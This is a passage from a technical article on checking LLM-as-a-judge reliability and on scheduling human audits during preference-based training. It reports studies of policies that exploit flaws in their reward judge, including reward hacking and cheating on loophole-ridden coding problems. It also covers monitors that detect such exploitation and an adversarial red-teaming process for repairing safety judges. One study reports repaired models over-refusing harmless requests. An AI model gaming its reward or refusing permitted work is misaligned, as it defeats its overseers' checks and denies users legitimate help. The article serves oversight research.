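Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by leaving out one rater at a time. They compare both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters, so neither has influenced the answer key. In the example, both would agree with each remaining rater 68% of the time. The test needs at least three raters and works with 50 to 100 examples, but the same raters must label every example.

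*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that last requirement, which would suit a company whose raters change from one explanation to the next. The test repeatedly resamples the labelled items, replaces one human label on each with the judge's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If chance-corrected agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement with the judge included must be at least 0.56. The margin still widens when people disagree more, but it depends on disagreement over individual items rather than the spread of a few raters' scores.

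This test also fails a judge unless the data show that it is good enough, whereas under the Netflix rule a judge passes until its score falls below the threshold. Across 18 models and 20 data sets, Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations with the default prompt, and the models passed in 71. About 100 items were often enough for the test, so Netflix's full weekly sample of 300 could support it, though perhaps not a separate test for new titles.

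### Five weeks without an alert

Netflix tested the explanations for five weeks on tens of millions of members. The judges stayed above the threshold on every measure in every weekly sample, both overall and for new titles. This is some evidence that the judges performed well, because even a judge as good as the raters would have had a fair chance of a false alarm, and the majority label favours the raters. But unusually wide margins could also explain it, and the published result does not include the weekly scores needed to check this.

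Kong and colleagues do not report a separate result for revised explanations, where over-optimisation would be easiest to see. The alert rule could not have supplied one, because revised explanations reach members only if the judges accept them. If people find even one bad text in that group, the judges' specificity there on the essential criteria is therefore zero. It would be more useful to compare the share of revised explanations that people reject with the share for accepted first drafts. Even then, finding no bad explanations among 100 revised ones would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

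Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. The team received no complaints from members about the quality of the explanations. These results suggest that the explanations are useful, but do not show how much the judges contributed, because the comparison group saw no explanations.

The evidence comes from several months of experiments rather than years of continuous operation. Netflix has not disclosed its essential criteria or the models it uses, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell how hard the judging is. An alert is supposed to start another round of tuning, followed by a manual review before the new instructions go into use. Because no alert occurred, Netflix has tested that process only offline.

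### Recurring faults that the scores missed

Even without an alert, people who read the weekly samples kept finding three kinds of problem:

- Some explanations were acceptable or not depending on how confidently they made their claim.
- Some comparisons went wrong in particular genres, such as those between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts.
- Some explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing or oddly phrased.

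Agreement scores can easily miss such problems. A judge that is wrong about all 6 stand-up comparisons in a sample of 300 loses only two percentage points of overall agreement. Confusing explanations may not affect agreement at all, because raters and judges will both pass them if the guidelines don't mention clarity.

When a fault recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines and retune the judges to match. Raters and judges then follow the same new standard, but labels from before and after the change are no longer fully comparable. Netflix adds each week's labels to its tuning data, so it may need to relabel old examples whose labels would change under the new guidelines.

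Better guidelines won't help if a judge lacks the information to apply them. For example, the metadata for two comedy specials may list the same genre and tone but omit a cultural difference that a human reviewer notices. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges with and without the source material that the text they were judging was supposed to follow. The judges' balanced accuracy was at most 0.587 without the source material and at least 0.775 with it.

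Poorly informed advice can also make a text worse. In an instruction-following task, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that was not given the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%. The Netflix judges are given much more of the information they need than that judge was. But for the stand-up comparisons, adding cultural context to the metadata might help more than rewriting the criteria. Comparing first drafts with their revisions would show whether the judges' advice had been making the text worse.

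## Scheduling human audits during preference-based training

Netflix can review its explanations weekly because the model that writes them stays largely the same. In preference-based training, the policy changes at every step, and a short run may end before a weekly review. Developers can instead hold on-policy audits, in which people label new answers from the current policy and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Developers have to decide when to hold these audits, which answers people should label, and what to do if the judge fails an audit.

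### Dates, steps, distance and warning signs

The simplest way to schedule human audits is by calendar. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes weekly rounds as typical of large projects, and a fixed day makes it easier to organise raters. But the amount of training between audits then depends on a team's computing power. With twice the hardware, a policy could change twice as much before anyone checked it.

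Counting training steps avoids that problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set a target number of labels for each point in a run of 2 million answers, paused training whenever raters fell behind, and retrained the reward model 19 times. New labels were important for summarisation but not for simpler changes of style, so the right interval depends on the task. It also depends on the flaw being exploited, since exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

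A team could also audit whenever the policy's KL divergence from its last audited version reaches a set threshold. This ties audits to how much the answers have changed, but the most damaging changes can be small. By the KL bound given earlier, a pattern can grow from 2% to 20% of all answers with a KL divergence of only 0.3 nats.

The remaining option is to wait for a warning sign in the training logs.

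| Warning sign | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in reward | A policy repeating a newly found flaw | Slow exploitation |
| Change in length | Padding, or answers shrinking to a few words | Flaws that leave length unchanged |
| Disagreement between judges | Flaws that only the training judge has | Flaws that both judges share |
| Newly frequent phrase or format | Stock phrases and stray symbols | Tricks that vary their wording |

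Warning signs can also appear in healthy runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge with an answer key on all 25,600 answers from each training run. The policy's answers grew longer, but its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below its true accuracy for all 100 steps. An audit prompted by the change in length would have found no reason to stop training.

Wang and colleagues tested automatic detectors on the logs of their six runs with exploitation. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the runs. An AI agent found all six by comparing early and late answers, guessing what the policy was exploiting and then counting how often it appeared. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in a run where the pattern spread gradually. But the agent could search later checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), which is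 easier than raising an alarm in time. The comparison also included no runs without exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Each method has gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. *FastHarness* (2026), which schedules reviews of a robot's actions, responds to warnings first, then to a scheduled interval, and also makes random audits. It bases the interval partly on a cautious estimate of the success rate, which for a perfect record of n reviews is n/(n + 3.84). Three successes count as 44%, and twenty as 84%. The estimate never discounts old successes, which would be risky for a policy in training because its early answers are weak evidence about its current ones.

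### What experiments have compared

No published study appears to compare human audits timed by date, training steps, KL divergence and warning signs. The closest experiment concerns how often to collect labels for training the judge. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters in four ways:

- **Offline:** collect all labels on the starting model's answers, then train the judge and the policy.
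- **Periodic:** retrain both from their starting points after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, and collect the next labels on the new policy's answers.
- **Online:** update both after every batch.
- **Online with chosen pairs:** also pick the pair of answers on which 100 versions of the judge disagree most.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method. With chosen pairs, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the offline result with 200,000. But the online methods differed in more than timing, since they also added a small constant to each training signal to prevent a collapse in performance. The periodic method needs 25,600 labels before its first update, so until then it is the same as the offline one. The labels also came from a reward model instead of human raters, and they were used to train the judge rather than check it.

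Better evidence is missing partly because human labels are expensive. *ActiveDPO* (2025) compares several rules for choosing which answers to label, giving each rule the same number of labels, but it uses a reward model as the labeller because human labels at every iteration would cost too much. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that pairing answers as in a Swiss chess tournament worked better than random pairing when labels were scarce. In *CoAct* (2026), an outside labeller handles selected pairs in each round and the model labels others itself. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective labelling to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These methods select which answers to label but don't determine when to check the judge.

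*When Should a Robot Replan?* (2026) offers a suitable design for the missing experiment. It compares adaptive, periodic, random and change-triggered updates to a robot's plan, and gives every schedule the same number of updates. Researchers could compare schedules for human audits in the same way, with an equal number of audits for each, using a task with an answer key to measure how much exploitation each schedule missed.

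### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose people agreed with the judge on 85% of pairs before training, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs is approximately

pairs = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old agreement and p₁ the new one. The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives the 80% chance of detection. The result is 91 pairs. Detecting a fall to 80% takes 342 pairs, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

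These figures apply to a single audit. If a team runs ten audits at the 5% level and the judge never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing each audit at the 0.5% level keeps the overall chance below 5%, but requires more labels.

| Fall in agreement | Pairs for one audit at 5% | Pairs for each of ten audits at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 165 |
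| 85% to 80% | 342 | 632 |
| 70% to 60% | 136 | 254 |

The last row is closer to the agreement that Bai and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues measured for their judges.

A team can save labels by confirming each alarm with a second, independent sample. Suppose the judge fails a sample if it agrees with people on 119 or fewer of 150 pairs. An unchanged judge with 85% agreement fails the first sample about 4% of the time and both samples only about 0.15% of the time, or 1.5% over ten audits. Auditing it takes about 156 labels on average, fewer than the 165 in the table. If agreement has fallen to 75%, the judge fails the first sample 91% of the time and both samples 83% of the time. However, a judge whose agreement has fallen to 80% fails both samples only 20% of the time. A team should therefore also combine the results of successive audits, using an e-process to control false alarms.

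All these calculations treat the original 85% as exact. If the team estimates it from a sample the same size as the audit, detecting a fall to 75% takes about 197 pairs in each sample, instead of 91 in the audit alone. A large calibration set is therefore worth paying for, since every later audit uses it.

### How many steps between audits

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues give a rough idea of how quickly exploitation can develop. In their main runs, a pattern had been rewarded at least 234 times before exploitation began. At a constant 4 rewarded responses per step, a pattern would reach that number in about 58 steps. But training makes rewarded patterns more common, and some patterns were rewarded at 2.6 times their starting rate. At that rate, it would take about 23 steps. These numbers come from small models with planted patterns, so they do not provide a safe interval between audits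 for other models.

Even when a team knows how often a pattern earns rewards at the start, the training settings can make exploitation begin earlier or later. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which small models trained on programming problems with loopholes. They defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the answers were cheats. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach this point sooner. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem also moved the onset.

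Runs with identical settings also varied. When Deng and colleagues used five such runs to predict the median onset in five others, the average error was 23.5%. An audit schedule based on one earlier run could therefore be badly wrong.

Their simulator reduced the error to 11.3% without running the new settings. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. It draws simulated answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities in ways it learned from ten real runs of a smaller model. Repeating this produces a range of likely onsets, which a team could use to schedule its first audit. That audit should come well before the predicted onset, because half of the answers are cheats at onset. The method also needs a detector that recognises the cheat, which a team won't have for an unknown flaw in its judge.

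The simulations still suggest shortening the interval between human audits when training generates more answers per problem, which made cheating start earlier, or moves from easy to hard problems, which made cheating worse.

### Random answers and suspicious answers

An audit needs a random sample of the current policy's answers to estimate how reliable the judge is on them. Sampling from all the answers collected so far would neglect the newest ones. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) derives a formula for the size of this effect when an agent adds one recorded attempt at a time and requests labels at a constant rate. Under this formula, with 100 attempts in total, a pair whose later attempt is the 11th receives nine times as many labels on average as a pair whose later attempt is the 51st.

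The random sample should also compare the current policy with the starting model, because pairs from a single policy can hide errors that the judge makes on both answers. The 2019 experiment on fine-tuning from human preferences sampled two answers from each model for every validation prompt to measure how often people preferred the trained policy.

Random samples are inefficient for finding rare flaws. A random sample of 150 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a flaw that appears in 2% of answers, but only a 53% chance if the flaw appears in 0.5%. Auditors may also overlook a single example. A second sample should therefore target answers with high scores, unusual lengths, newly common phrases or conflicting verdicts from two judges.

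People will probably find more errors in a targeted sample than in the policy's answers as a whole. To correct for this, the team needs to know the probability with which it selected each answer. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) builds estimates from samples of this kind. With f for the judge's score, y for the human label and π for the probability of selection, the estimated average quality is

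average of [f + (y − f)/π if people labelled the answer, and f if they did not]

Dividing by π makes each labelled answer also represent similar unlabelled ones. The same weighting works for counting errors. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers, of which 200 look suspicious, and the team labels a random 20% of the suspicious answers and 1.5% of the others.

| Group | Answers | Labelled | Wrongly rewarded answers found | Estimated total |
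|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 200 | 40 | 10 | 10 / 0.20 = 50 |
| Other | 9,800 | 147 | 3 | 3 / 0.015 = 200 |

The estimated error rate is 250 in 10,000, or 2.5%. Pooling the labels without weighting them would give 13 in 187, or 7%. Every answer must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that people never check.

Methods that choose which pairs to label for training the judge need the same correction. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs of nearly equal quality because they are the most ambiguous and so the most informative to label. Agreement on these pairs would be low even if the judge hadn't changed.

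In an audit, pairwise comparisons can test whether the judge ranks answers correctly, but measuring its false-positive rate requires people to label individual answers as good or bad. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed budget between ground-truth labels and pairwise preferences.

### Does sampling by uncertainty help?

Concentrating human labels on answers about which the judge is uncertain may not reduce the number of labels needed. Li, who proposed the anchor monitor, cites a proof that such sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget for estimating prediction-powered means, which combine many model scores with a few human labels. However, the original result is narrower than Li's description of it.

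Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, consider items that arrive one at a time. Their theory covers rules that use only past items to set the chance of requesting a label for the current one. The best such rule settles on the highest constant rate the budget allows, because a higher rate always reduces the noise. They have only experimental evidence for rules that do look at the current item. On three real data sets and one artificial one, an uncertainty-based rule gave intervals about as wide as a constant rate did.

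Sampling by uncertainty could still help a team that knew where its judge made mistakes. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 on 90% of answers and 0.9 on the rest. Sampling answers in proportion to their typical error would need 36% as many labels as uniform sampling for the same noise from labelling. In practice, the team has to predict these errors, and a judge may be most confident about the answers it misjudges. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a compromise between uniform sampling and the team's own rule, designed to be at least as precise as either.

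Sfyraki and Wang also assume that the items and their labels come from a fixed distribution, and estimate a single average. Their result doesn't cover a policy that changes during training, the search for rare flaws, or the timing of audits. It supports using a random sample for the main estimate, but it isn't an argument against a targeted search for new exploits.

### A schedule for a 300-step run

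The following schedule is for a run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step, like those of Lyu and colleagues. It assumes that the judge initially agrees with people on 85% of pairs. The label counts follow from the calculations above, but nobody has tested this schedule as a whole.

| When | What people label | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 random pairs from the starting policy, with a second label on 100 | 700 |
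| Steps 25, 75, 125, 175, 225 and 275 | 40 targeted answers each time | 240 |
| Steps 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 | 150 random pairs from the current policy, with a second label on 50; 100 pairs against the starting model; 40 targeted answers | 2,040 |
| After an alarm, up to three times | 150 new random pairs and 50 pairs from before training | 600 |
| Total | | 3,580 |

Software checks the logs every ten steps for the warning signs listed earlier. A warning can bring the next audit forward, but the team never delays an audit because there were no warnings. The team saves a checkpoint whenever people label answers. If several of the 40 targeted answers earned undeserved rewards in the same way, the team runs a full audit immediately.

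At a full audit, the judge fails the agreement test if it matches people on 119 or fewer of the 150 pairs. The second labels help the team check whether the pairs have simply become closer in quality. Like the mean residual test, the 100 comparisons with the starting model check whether the judge overstates the policy's progress. If the judge and people disagree on about a fifth of those comparisons, the sample has an 80% chance of detecting an overstatement of about 11 percentage points.

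| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The judge passes both tests and people find no repeated flaw | Continue |
| The judge still ranks answers correctly, but its scores are too high or too low by a similar amount | Recalibrate the scores and continue |
| A second sample confirms the fall in agreement, or people find a repeated flaw that is still rare | Pause, collect new labels, retrain the judge and resume from the current checkpoint |
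| The flaw is common, or people like the policy less than they did at the previous audit | Retrain the judge and return to the last checkpoint that passed |

Recalibration, like adding the mean residual, can correct a reported average, but it cannot fix a judge that ranks a flattering answer above a useful one.

The fourth row needs a threshold for "common". A sensible choice is five percentage points above the pattern's starting rate, the rise Lyu and colleagues used to define exploitation. If the result for the decline in human preference is close, the team should collect more comparisons, since the standard error on 100 pairs is about five points.

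Retraining the judge requires more labels than the audit provides. Based on the experiments of Wolf and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, setting aside 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons is a reasonable starting point. The team should keep some labels out of the judge's training data for the next test, then measure the new judge's agreement with human labels on both old and new answers before resuming policy training.

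### Repairing the judge before the policy

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, tested a repair process for safety training. They matched the repair to the kind of failure:

- If the judge rewards a harmful answer that the policy would not write, they retrain the judge.
- If the policy writes a harmful answer but the judge scores it low, they train the policy.
- If the policy writes a harmful answer and the judge rewards it, they retrain the judge and then the policy.

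The order in the last case matters because a policy trained on the old judge would still earn rewards for harmful answers.

To find failures, another language model combined topics, fictional identities, goals and tactics into adversarial requests. It used successful combinations more often as the search went on. For each request, it wrote a harmful answer and a safe one as training examples for the judge. The researchers collected 4,000 samples, retrained a 4-billion-parameter reward model, and then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

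Repairing the judge and then the policy raised the share of safe answers on the HarmBench requests from 75% to 95%. Repairing only the policy, with 3,000 adversarial requests and the original judge, raised it to 86%. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this difference, because repairing both models with only 2,000 samples raised the share to 91%. These results support repairing the judge first, at least for this pair of models.

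The whole process took about 13 hours on eight graphics processors: 9 hours to find failures, 2.5 to retrain the judge and 1.5 to retrain the policy. In a second search, the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues suggest that removing the remaining failures would make the model too cautious. The policy wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests without training data that discouraged unnecessary refusals, and 10% with it. After a failed audit, a team should therefore label both the bad answers and good answers that resemble them.

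Another AI judge identified the failures and measured the final safety rates. Three security researchers checked its verdicts on 100 answers from the first search. They agreed with all its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. But those answers predate the repair, so the check doesn't show how reliable the judge was on the repaired policy's answers. A human audit after the repair would show that.

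The team should label another 40 targeted answers about ten steps after training resumes instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. In three of the runs by Lyu and colleagues with two planted patterns, the policy began exploiting the second pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps after it began exploiting the first.

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods eventually collapsed, and that returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse gave worse results than preventing it. But continuing from a damaged policy can be even worse, since Wolf and colleagues' badly over-optimised policies did not recover even with new labels. To avoid discarding more training than necessary, the team can audit saved checkpoints between the last pass and the failure. For example, if step 50 passed and step 100 failed, a full audit of the step 75 checkpoint could save 25 steps of training.

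### Cost, delay and unreliable raters

The schedule uses 3,580 labels if the team needs all three confirmation samples. This is about 3% of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, so it is modest for a large project. It may be too much for a small experiment, particularly if the raters must be doctors or lawyers. A smaller team could keep the targeted checks and run fewer full audits. This would be better than shrinking every sample, because an audit of 30 pairs would miss most of the declines it was meant to detect.

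Labelling also takes time. If each full audit takes a day, pausing training for all six adds six days. The team can instead keep training during each audit and discard the extra steps if the judge fails. Discarding them wastes some computing power, but no bad policy goes into use as long as the team waits for the final audit before releasing the model.

Rater error is harder to handle because it can look like judge error. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, raters do so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 86% of pairs. If tired or poorly briefed raters are right only 85% of the time, agreement falls to 78%, and the judge will probably fail the audit even though it hasn't changed.

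Raters' expectations of the policy can also affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video intended to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly shifted their preferences. It also recommends showing raters representative examples of the current policy's behaviour as training proceeds. That may improve the labels, but a team that changes how it briefs raters between audits can't tell whether a change in their agreement with the judge came from the judge or the briefing.

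For this reason, each confirmation sample includes 50 pairs from before training. If raters now disagree with the old labels on those pairs much more often than raters did originally, the team should check its raters before retraining the judge. Fifty pairs will reveal only a large change. To detect a smaller one, the team would have to combine several samples or ask experienced raters to settle the disputed cases.
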